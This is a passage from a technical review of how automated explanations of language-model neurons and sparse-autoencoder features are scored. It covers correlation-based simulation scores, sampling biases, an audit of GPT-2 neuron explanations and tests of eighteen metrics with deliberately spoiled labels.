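An image in the top 0.2% of activations had about 7.6 times the average effect, but there were far too few of these images to account for most of a neuron's effect. Weaker activations could also have a different subject. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

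These percentages do not apply directly to SAE features. The study averaged each neuron's activation over the whole image, and this average is rarely exactly zero, so removing the neuron can change the output on almost any image. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so removing it from those tokens changes nothing. For SAEs, the relevant comparison is between strong and weak activations on the tokens where the feature is active.

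EleutherAI made that comparison for explanations, also in 2024, by dividing each feature's nonzero activations into ten equal groups, or deciles. On SAEs trained on GPT-2, it found that explanations did worse in the lower deciles, especially when the dictionary was small. Explanations written from only the top examples were narrow and did worse on weak activations than those written from examples across the whole range. EleutherAI considered this unsurprising, since an explainer should do better when the examples it learns from resemble those in the test.

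The later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on more than 500 features, with 100 activating texts for each, ten from every decile, and 100 non-activating texts. Explanations written from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts than those written from examples across all deciles, but their accuracy fell faster as activation weakened. Some of the explanations from all deciles were too broad to be meaningful. The paper points out that a test on only the strongest examples would have missed the difference between the two kinds of explanation.

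Writing explanations from top examples is still common. In July 2026, Van der Ben and colleagues called the ten highest-activating sequences the standard choice and used them in their own experiments. A top-and-random correlation is a poor check on this practice because weaker activations have little influence on either the explanation or the score.

The decile results don't show whether the explanations were bad or the weak activations had no pattern to explain. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested for a pattern directly, using features from SAEs trained on a small model called SmolLM2. A person or a language model saw four texts that activated a feature, all from the same decile, and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. People averaged 65% overall and 78% in the highest deciles. Language models'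 accuracy was up to 20% lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even for weak activations. Weak activations of these features therefore often have a pattern that an explanation could describe.

Paulo and Belrose then asked whether strong and weak activations have the same meaning. All five texts now activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When the other four were from the strongest decile and the odd one was from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, picked it out 51% of the time. With the deciles reversed, it succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Apparently, the strong texts share something that a weak text lacks, while the weak texts vary too much for a strong one to stand out. They conclude that most of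 these features can't both be on-off switches and have a single meaning.

An activation level can also carry information. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. One unit in such a model counts brackets, taking distinct values for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. An explanation that mentioned only the strongest case would leave out the intermediate value. The paper argues that a full account of an SAE feature must explain why it activates as strongly as it does, or claim that the strength doesn't matter.

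### The case for discounting them

Many researchers would defend a score that gives weak activations little weight because they consider those activations partly noise. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens where the activation was above 5, but only 25% of those where the feature was barely active. One explanation they offer for this kind of inconsistency is that the SAE has learned a direction slightly different from the one the model uses, so the feature activates weakly on unrelated text. If so, a complete description of the feature's behavior would include the SAE's errors.

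*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that a feature's highest activations commonly have a clear focus and its lower ones are noisier. At lower activations, a feature connected with the Space Shuttle responded to "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space, and to "enterprise" in a text about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. These responses are mistakes if the feature represents the Space Shuttle, but they aren't random, and someone using the feature to find texts about spaceflight would want to know about them.

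Some researchers exclude weak activations by definition. Zhang and Wang call a feature monosemantic if the inputs that activate it strongly enough share a coherent meaning, so activations below the threshold don't affect whether it qualifies. *SAEExplainer* (2026) treats strong, localized activations as the most meaningful sign that a feature is present. In its test of an explanation, a language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the maximum token activation, averaged over the texts in each group, is higher for the first group. For the feature with strong and weak triggers, the explanations "A", "B" and "A and B" could all pass.

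A better argument for discounting weak activations is that they affect the model's output less. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores that determine next-token probabilities is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues therefore say that interpreting the large activations correctly matters most. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) complicates this argument for larger models. In tests that included Llama 3 8B, few weakly active features showed signs of influencing the output, but a high activation didn't reliably indicate influence either. The study compared different features on the same input, so it doesn't establish how the effects of one feature's strong and weak activations compare.

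Even if effects are proportional to activation, a correlation discounts B too heavily. The activations add up to 100 for A and 80 for B, so B would have 44% of the total effect, but it accounts for only about 12% of the squared deviations. A defender of correlation could answer that changes in the output probabilities are what matter. The divergence in OpenAI's ablation score grows with the square of a small change, so that score should also discount weak activations steeply. We should therefore expect the two scores to agree, as they tended to, but their agreement can't show that the discount is right.

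If weak activations were only noise, an SAE should lose little without them. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried removing them by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1. They worked with SAEs and with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a component's output from its input. They hoped to eliminate features like one in an ordinary transcoder that responded to documentation inside Python code in the top seven deciles of its activation range and to a wide variety of other text below that.

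The binary features got better average scores, but the networks reconstructed the model's internal state less accurately. They also developed more features that were active unusually often, and these were hard to interpret. The most frequent was active on just over half of all tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the advantage disappeared in the smaller of their two models, although it survived in a single run on the larger one. They suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. They haven't proved this, but the loss of accuracy suggests that the variation in strength carried useful information.

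A feature's weak activations can mix errors with useful information, and a correlation discounts both equally. A researcher who believes the weak activations are noise can still write an honest explanation by limiting its scope. For example, "Arabic script, when strongly active" makes a narrower claim than "Arabic script". But if the simulator predicts the same activations from both explanations, both get the same score.

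### Rank correlation and ties at zero

Bricken and colleagues wanted to test explanations on the whole range of a feature's activations. They scored each explanation on random texts, six examples from the feature's top activation interval, and two from each of twelve other intervals. They also included twenty examples in which the feature's top tokens appeared outside their usual context, which can expose an explanation that names the right word but ignores its surroundings.

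Spearman's rank correlation suits the same purpose. It replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, gives tied values their average position, and then computes an ordinary correlation. Only the order of the activations matters, so it makes no difference that an activation of 10 is five times as large as an activation of 2. Bricken and colleagues found that the ordinary correlation of the original values led to almost identical conclusions. Their results are therefore better evidence for sampling across activation levels than for using ranks.

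Using ranks gives very different results on the original 1,000 tokens, where active tokens are not oversampled. The last row of the next table uses the correct strengths, but its predictions for inactive tokens vary slightly, between 0 and 0.05.

| Explanation | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| A, and B a fifth as strongly | 1 | 1 |
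| B, and A a fifth as strongly | 0.44 | 0.999 |
| A, and B a fifth as strongly, with uneven zeros | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation penalizes leaving out B, but it barely penalizes getting the strengths wrong. The 950 inactive tokens share an average rank of 475.5, while B tokens are at 970.5 and A tokens at 995.5. B tokens are 495 places above inactive tokens, but A tokens are only 25 places above B tokens. An explanation that reverses the strengths of A and B therefore scores 0.999.

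Small differences between predictions near zero cause a worse problem. OpenAI's simulator predicts a probability-weighted average, so it may give one inactive token 0.01 and another 0.02. Such differences hardly affect the ordinary correlation, but ranking gives each of the 950 inactive tokens a separate position, although their real activations are all tied. The best explanation then scores 0.38, less than "A" gets with exact zeros. Bricken and colleagues largely avoided this because Claude predicted whole numbers from 0 to 9, which keeps most of the ties. With a simulator that gives decimals, the rank correlation could depend more on rounding than on the content of the explanation.

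Bricken and colleagues also tried reweighting their sample so that each kind of example counted as much as it would in ordinary text. Their features were typically active on one in a thousand to one in a million tokens, so almost all the weight went to random examples on which the feature was inactive. An explanation could score well if it led the simulator to predict zero nearly everywhere, and even a small rate of false alarms lowered the score sharply. The reweighting therefore favored overly narrow explanations.

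## An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations of GPT-2 neurons

OpenAI published its neuron explanations along with their scores, so outside researchers could check whether a high score meant an accurate explanation. In 2023, Huang and colleagues checked 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neuron was inactive on more than a third of the inputs that fitted its explanation, and the explanation missed half of the inputs that activated the neuron.

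### How the audit worked

The researchers drew the 300 explanations at random from about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL by their count. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* gives a lower count of just over 1,000, but either way the sample comes from OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations.

Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a set of strings and counted the neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". Strictly speaking, it also covers "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of referring to those years, so any test can use only a sample of the set.

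They built two groups of sentences for each explanation. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. If the neuron stayed inactive on such a word, they counted a false alarm. To find misses, they searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and left out the invalid and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling, so they used a simple program for those.

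The explanations averaged 0.64 in precision and 0.50 in recall. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired neurons with explanations at random, F1 fell to 0.00. GPT-4's explanations therefore contained information about their neurons, but Huang and colleagues considered it risky to rely on them for later work.

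The definition of an active neuron is open to objection because it counts even the weakest activation, while OpenAI's claim for its best explanations covered only top activations. Low recall is unsurprising under this definition, since the explanation "A" in the earlier example scored 0.93 with a recall of 20%. But someone who reads the explanation "days of the week" can't tell that it applies only to strong activations.

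The audit also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score. All 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. For example, if the correlation were 0.6 across all neurons, and simulation scores varied only a fifth as much in the sample as in the whole population, the usual formula for a restricted range would predict a correlation of about 0.15 in the sample. Random error in either measure would lower it further. With 300 neurons, the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, so there is no sign that an explanation with a score of 0.95 is more accurate than one with 0.80. The audit can't show whether an explanation with a score of 0.9 is more accurate than one with 0.2, because it included no low-scoring explanations.

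### What the explanations got wrong

Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Many of the false alarms occurred because the explanation left out context. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", apparently missing the preposition "on" before them. The false alarms involved days that did not follow "on", and the neuron was also consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they did.

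Huang and colleagues also read 100 explanations that had missed something. In at least six, the neuron was active on the opposite of the concept. For the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations had a similar distribution for both kinds of adjective, so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether small or large. In most of the other cases, the neuron was active on a coherent second topic unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

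If a concept is spread over many neurons, several of them together might match an explanation better than one does. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, to neurons whose explanations had similar meanings, and did the same for randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
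| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The fit improves with more neurons, but with 16 the explanations hardly help. A probe can recover many concepts from almost any small set of neurons, so the 0.73 is weak evidence that GPT-4 described those neurons correctly.

### Why ten excerpts rarely expose a false claim

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how an explanation with so many errors can score above 0.8. The neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", half of which is false. In their own test, about half of the sentences would contain "2001", so the precision would be about 50%.

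In a top-and-random sample, the five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the false half of the explanation normally matters only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share q of all excerpts does, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

when q is small. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the false explanation can get a perfect score. It would take about 693 random excerpts to have an even chance of finding a single "2001". The formula probably understates the chance somewhat, because an excerpt about the year 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 as well.

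Even when "2001" appears, the penalty is small. Suppose the 640 tokens in the sample include five cases of "2000" and one of "2001", and the simulator predicts the same activation for all six. The correlation is still 0.91. It falls to 0.70 only if "2001" is as common as "2000".

EleutherAI's example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" comes from a real neuron in GPT-2. According to the contributions list in Bills and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao discovered the neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), with Gao as first author, later reported that an explanation covering every "stop" gets a high simulation score, and that the score "disproportionately depends on recall".

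To illustrate the imbalance, suppose the top excerpts contain "don't stop" three times and "won't stop" twice, all with the same activation, and no other "stop" appears in the sample.

| Explanation | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | none | 1 |
| the word "stop" | too broad | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | too narrow | 0.77 |

The narrow explanation loses points because the top excerpts contain the cases it misses. The sample has no "stop" in the wrong context, such as "bus stop", so the broad explanation is not penalized. When the context is uncertain, an explainer therefore scores better by leaving it out.

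Random texts become worse at catching overly broad explanations as features become sparser. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts without the feature are very diverse and seldom contain the right word in the wrong context. The paper adds that EleutherAI's own yes-or-no scores have the same weakness when their counterexamples are random. Measuring precision properly would require simulating activations on far more text, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator.

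The explanations had lower recall than precision, but this doesn't contradict the claim that simulation scoring favors recall. The audit counted misses among all strings that activate the neuron, while the simulation score mainly penalizes misses among the strongest activations. The score therefore favors recall on the texts in its sample, which falls far short of completeness. In these examples, incomplete explanations score well because of the choice of texts. Tests of 18 metrics with deliberately spoiled labels address whether the correlation formula also contributes.

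### Broad explanations and vague ones

A broad explanation describes a definite set of inputs that is too large. "The word 'stop'" is broad for the neuron above, but it clearly covers "bus stop", so that one input is enough to prove it wrong. A vague explanation does not describe a definite set, so it is unclear which inputs would prove it wrong.

Huang and colleagues give "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" as an example of an ambiguous explanation. It could mean that the neuron is active only on periods, or on all sentence-ending punctuation but mainly periods. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is ambiguous in the same way. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. Atkinson and Feucht remark that many of the best-performing explanations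 are extremely vague.

The audit's precision and recall do not penalize vagueness, because the researchers left out ambiguous sentences. A simulator has to assign a number to every token, so it must choose an interpretation. Suppose a 640-token sample contains 30 periods and 10 question or exclamation marks. The next table shows how three interpretations of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" would score for two neurons, each of which activates equally on every token it responds to.

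| Simulator's interpretation | Neuron active on periods only | Neuron active on all three marks |
|---|---|---|
| Periods only | 1 | 0.86 |
| All three marks equally | 0.86 | 1 |
| Periods, and the other marks half as strongly | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Because OpenAI's simulator averages over possible activations, it can easily produce the intermediate predictions in the last row. The same vague phrase then scores at least 0.96 for both neurons. An explainer that cannot tell which of the two neurons it is describing would average 0.93 by guessing with a definite phrase and 0.96 by using the vague one. Intermediate predictions are reasonable if the explainer is uncertain, but an honest explanation would state the uncertainty. A reader cannot tell from the word "specifically" whether the question mark is included.

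A vague explanation can also score well because the simulator picks the right interpretation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature whose explanation mentions the "prevalence of logical operators and conjunctions", along with addition, contrast and comparison. In a sentence about "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly predicted that the feature would be active only on "plus". But the explanation doesn't rule out "and", which is also a conjunction. The explanation scored 0.73, and some of that score should be attributed to the simulator. A person using the explanation to search for texts might reasonably have looked for "and".

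Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, although people would need training to read them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since tried a structured language for describing features. A formal language could make explanations less vague, but they could still be too broad. A search pattern that matches every "stop" is definite but would still be wrong about the neuron in the example.

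### What the neurons do in the model

A simulation score depends only on the neuron's activations. Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero would stop it from affecting the rest of the network but leave its activations and score unchanged. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests of whether the neurons help the model use the concepts in their explanations.

The researchers used a method called an interchange intervention. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. They recorded a neuron's activation on the 2000 sentence, then ran the model on the 2023 sentence with the recorded activation in place of the normal one. If the neuron carries the year in a way that matters for this task, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

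A single neuron rarely has much influence, so they swapped whole groups of neurons. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and wrote two tasks for each. These concepts cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. One task for locations was to name a country's capital, and one for verbs was to continue a sentence in the past tense. Each task had 256 pairs of sentences, and they measured the share of pairs in which the model's answer changed as predicted.

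The researchers compared three ways of choosing which neurons to swap. One used GPT-4's explanations and their scores, another picked neurons at random, and the third picked neurons whose real activations best distinguished the concept's words from other words in the test sentences. Choosing by explanation worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. It worked better than random for numbers, but far less well than choosing by real activations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by real activations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer.

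The comparison favored the last method somewhat, because that method used activations on the test sentences. Even so, it shows that some groups of neurons did carry the concepts and that the explanations failed to identify them. The result does not prove that the explanations misdescribed the neurons' activations, because a neuron could be active on every verb and play no part in choosing the past tense. But anyone who wants to edit a model by changing "the neurons for verbs" needs to know what effects those neurons have, and a score based on activations cannot measure them.

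Researchers have found the same gap in SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Partly for such cases, the paper proposes intervention scoring, which grades an explanation by the feature's effect on the output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that features that seem to represent reasoning can track simpler cues that occur alongside it. In a small test, changing these features hardly affected the model's benchmark results. By May 2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* treated it as established that labels based on activations can fail a causal test.

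### Do the findings apply to SAE features?

One objection to the audit is that it tested a weak method, based on the 2023 model GPT-4, on neurons, which are hard to explain because they are often polysemantic. Huang and colleagues largely accept the point about neurons, since they doubt that single neurons are the right thing to explain. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that explanations of SAE features score well above explanations of neurons. However, it used yes-or-no scores with random counterexamples, so its comparison could miss explanations that are too broad.

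Later studies found the same fault. In 2024, EleutherAI asked a model to write ten texts from each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 SAE features. For a significant fraction, the texts did not activate the feature, although poor writing by the model could be part of the reason. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also reports that explanations tend to be too broad. It tested explanations on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, which exposed false explanations more effectively.

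*SAEExplainer* reports an extreme case from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations. The site labeled a feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it. The feature responded to material about the programming language Dart. This example was chosen to showcase the paper's own explainer, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

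Part of the problem lies in the features themselves. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using explanations. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. The features came from a dictionary of about a million for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

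In a blind test, people judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from real activating texts, compared with 83% of the real ones, so the failures were not simply due to bad imitation. For these features, even a careful description of the activating texts would produce many false alarms. Such features were only about 6% of the high-scoring ones, but the researchers had already removed rare features and those that needed a long context, which may have left simpler ones. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. In early trials, when Tian and colleagues included automated explanations in the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often. They believe some of the explanations were too general.

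The most recent check suggests that explanations now vary widely in quality. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*) built a detector of AI-written text from SAE features so that people could read the reasons for its decisions. They graded explanations by the rank correlation between predicted and real activation levels of whole documents. As an informal check, they had language models turn some of the explanations into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the real activations. About half of these explanations had an F1 of at least 0.995, compared with an average of 0.56 for GPT-2's neurons. The other half were too broad to varying degrees.

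Dugan and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably leave out "Hello", and the explanation "Tom" will still get a perfect score. A larger sample from the same data would not reveal the error. Someone would have to write a sentence in which "Tom" doesn't follow "Hello", just as Huang and colleagues wrote sentences to test the explanations of their 300 neurons.

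## Eighteen metrics tested with deliberately spoiled labels

Overly broad explanations can get high simulation scores because the sampled texts rarely contain a counterexample, but the correlation formula may also contribute. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) reports tests that help separate the two causes. The researchers deliberately made correct explanations too narrow or too broad, then checked whether each of 18 metrics gave the spoiled version a lower score. Correlation passed when the inputs were a fair sample of the data but failed with top-and-random sampling.

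### Recall favors "animal" and precision favors "dog"

The paper begins with an invented neuron that is active only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The next table adds correlations to the paper's numbers. The explanation "animal" fits all six pictures, so its correlation would be undefined on these alone. The correlations therefore assume another 94 pictures without animals.

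| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.81 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.57 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat". Only correlation gives "pet" the single highest score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that human studies using only the most activating pictures in effect measure recall alone.

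### Removing and adding labels

The tests represent an explanation as a list of "yes" or "no" labels that record whether it fits each input. The missing-labels test makes the explanation too narrow by changing each "yes" to "no" with probability one half. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by changing each "no" to "yes" with probability k/(n − k), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number that originally had a "yes". This roughly doubles the number of "yes" labels.

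Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the spoiled labels lowered the score by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell by more than that for over 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that matched their labels exactly. The real units came from image classifiers and from GPT-2. Most were output units, whose correct label follows from what the network learned to predict. For hidden neurons, they used the label that overlapped most with the strongest activations.

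| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

A rate near 50% is no better than chance. Removing labels at random doesn't change precision on average, so precision rises about as often as it falls. With top-and-random sampling, extra labels lowered the correlation for 48% of the units in the smaller GPT-2 model and 51% in GPT-2 XL. The rate was above 93% for units that detect features of birds, such as wing color. The researchers had kept only bird features present in at least 5% of the pictures, so random pictures were more likely to expose a false label.

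Besides correlation and F1, three metrics passed: cosine similarity, intersection over union (the overlap between the labels and the activations), and the area under the precision–recall curve. Making the spoiled explanations worse did little to help top-and-random sampling detect them. In one image classifier, tripling the labels instead of doubling them raised the detection rate only from 45% to 48%.

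Real explanations don't go wrong at random, so the researchers also replaced labels with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. This lowered the uniform correlation for 99.6% of units but the top-and-random correlation for only 70.1%. The second result is better than with random labels but still a failure.

### Matching units to known explanations

A metric could pass both tests and still score a completely wrong explanation above the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore scored every unit against every candidate label and ranked all the pairs. A good metric puts the correct pairs at the top. With 1,000 units and 1,000 labels, only one pair in 1,000 is correct, so they summarized each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. The area is 1 if every correct pair outranks every wrong one and close to 0 if the ranking is random.

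The next table gives the average over ten combinations of model, dataset and label source. The last two columns are for one image classifier, before and after the researchers added 400 broader categories and units for them.

| Metric | Average | Specific labels only | Broader labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |
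| Rank correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |

Correlation had the best average of all the metrics. The last two columns show that top-and-random sampling identifies the right label almost perfectly when the wrong ones describe something else, but does much worse when some of them are broader versions of the right one. Recall has the same weakness to a greater degree.

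### Why correlation treats the two faults alike

For a feature that is either on or off, the correlation depends on three shares of the inputs. Let a be the share that activates the feature, c the share that fits the explanation, and h the share that does both. Then

r = (h − ac) / √[a(1 − a) × c(1 − c)]

If both the feature and the explanation are rare, ac is usually tiny compared with h, and 1 − a and 1 − c are close to 1. This leaves

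r ≈ h / √(ac) = √[(h/c) × (h/a)] = √(precision × recall)

An explanation that is twice as broad as it should be has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. One that covers only half of the active inputs has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Both score √0.5, or about 0.71. In the paper's simulations with rare features, the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.146 in both tests, which also corresponds to r = 0.71.

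For common features, the balance disappears and the formula penalizes excess breadth more than missed inputs. If a feature is active on almost half of the inputs, an explanation that is twice as broad as it should be covers nearly every input, and its correlation is only 0.04. An explanation that misses half of the active inputs still gets 0.58.

### What top-and-random sampling hides

Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. As in OpenAI's samples, only the random inputs can reveal a false alarm. If a share γ of inputs activates the feature, the extra-labels test adds false labels to about the same share, and the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has a false label is

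1 − (1 − γ)²⁵

This formula closely predicts how often the test lowered the score of the simulated units:

| Share of inputs that activate the feature | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A single false alarm also lowers the correlation only slightly, from 1 to 0.96. The next table compares typical scores for a feature that is active on 0.1% of inputs.

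| Explanation | All inputs | 25 top and 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 |
| Twice too broad | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Covers half of the active inputs | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The formula is the same in both columns, so the preference for the broad explanation comes from the sample. But the top-and-random sample both overrepresents strong activations and is far smaller than the full datasets behind the other scores. With 25 top inputs and 25,000 random ones, the broad explanation would score about 0.82. Oversampling strong activations distorts the scores most when there are too few random inputs to balance it.

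OpenAI's samples contain more text. Suppose five tokens are peaks and the other 635 are typical of ordinary text. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, an explanation twice too broad has a 47% chance of wrongly predicting activity on at least one of the 635. That explanation would score about 0.95 on average, while the one that misses half of the active tokens would still score about 0.7. The bias is therefore milder than in the paper's version but in the same direction. It can account for much of the gap that Huang and colleagues found between simulation scores and F1.

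### The rank correlation results depend on ties

The very low result for rank correlation should be read with more caution. When two series contain only zeros and ones, and tied values share their average rank, rank correlation equals ordinary correlation, because ranking only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. The two metrics should therefore have had identical results on the simulated units.

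For units active on 0.1% of inputs, the ordinary correlation fell every time in both tests, but the rank correlation fell only 22.7% of the time with missing labels and 3.2% of the time with extra ones. The rank calculation must have given tied values different ranks, which puts the many inputs labeled "no" in an arbitrary order.

On real units, ordering ties at random could hide the signal. Suppose a unit has a different activation on every image, and the correct label fits the top 0.1% (γ = 0.001). With ties in random order, the expected rank correlation is 3γ(1 − γ), or 0.003, which is smaller than the random variation expected with 50,000 images. Giving tied images their average rank would raise it to √(3γ(1 − γ)), or about 0.05.

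Rank correlation would still be a poor choice for these units. Suppose that terrier pictures rank, on average, above 95% of all images by their activation of a beagle unit. If both breeds are equally common, "terrier" scores 90% as high as "beagle". But the figure of 0.085 is little guide to the rank correlations of Bricken and colleagues, whose sampling and whole-number predictions largely avoided these problems.

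### Faults that the tests can't detect

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both tests, but its result for matching units to labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of the units for bird features. This shift doesn't affect correlation, which subtracts the mean. The tests change which inputs an explanation covers but never the predicted strength, so a metric can pass them without measuring calibration at all.

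The tests also remove labels without regard to activation strength. The earlier feature has ten strong A tokens and forty weak B tokens. Removing a random half of the labels from the explanation "A and B" lowers its correlation from 0.74 to about 0.52, as the missing-labels test requires, but removing all forty B labels raises it to 0.93. Correlation therefore passes the test even though it can reward an explanation for omitting weak activations, and this fault does come from the formula.

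Most of the labels were also correct, whereas a simulator makes mistakes. Suppose a simulator given a good explanation predicts every real activation correctly, but also predicts full activation on 1% of inactive tokens. For a feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens, the false alarms outnumber the hits ten to one, and the correlation over all text is only 0.30. In a top-and-random sample like OpenAI's, the same simulator would score about 0.66. Top-and-random sampling can therefore protect good explanations from a mediocre simulator, but it does so by hiding false alarms, whether they come from the simulator or from the explanation.

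Three of the ten matching experiments used guessed labels from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image. Uniform correlation averaged 0.84 there and top-and-random correlation averaged 0.58, so the gap persisted. The area under the precision–recall curve did better than correlation in all three. The researchers warn that output units may differ systematically from the hidden ones that people usually want to explain.

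### Importance sampling

Scoring an explanation on all available text takes too much compute, so Oikarinen and colleagues suggest continuing to oversample active inputs and correcting for it afterwards with importance sampling. Each input gets a weight of p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is its probability under the method actually used.

The correction works poorly when the sample has only a few random inputs. For example, a dataset of 100,000 inputs might contain 100 that activate a feature and another 100 that are false alarms, meaning they fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. In a sample of 25 active and 25 random inputs, each active input represents 4 inputs and each random one represents about 4,000. About 97.5% of samples contain no false alarm, so the estimated correlation is 1. In nearly all the rest, one false alarm counts as about 4,000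 and the estimate drops to 0.16, while the true value is 0.71. Bricken and colleagues had similar trouble when they reweighted their samples.

A better method is to choose more informative inputs, as in the crowdsourcing study of image neurons described earlier. Its published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gives the ideal sampling rule as

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

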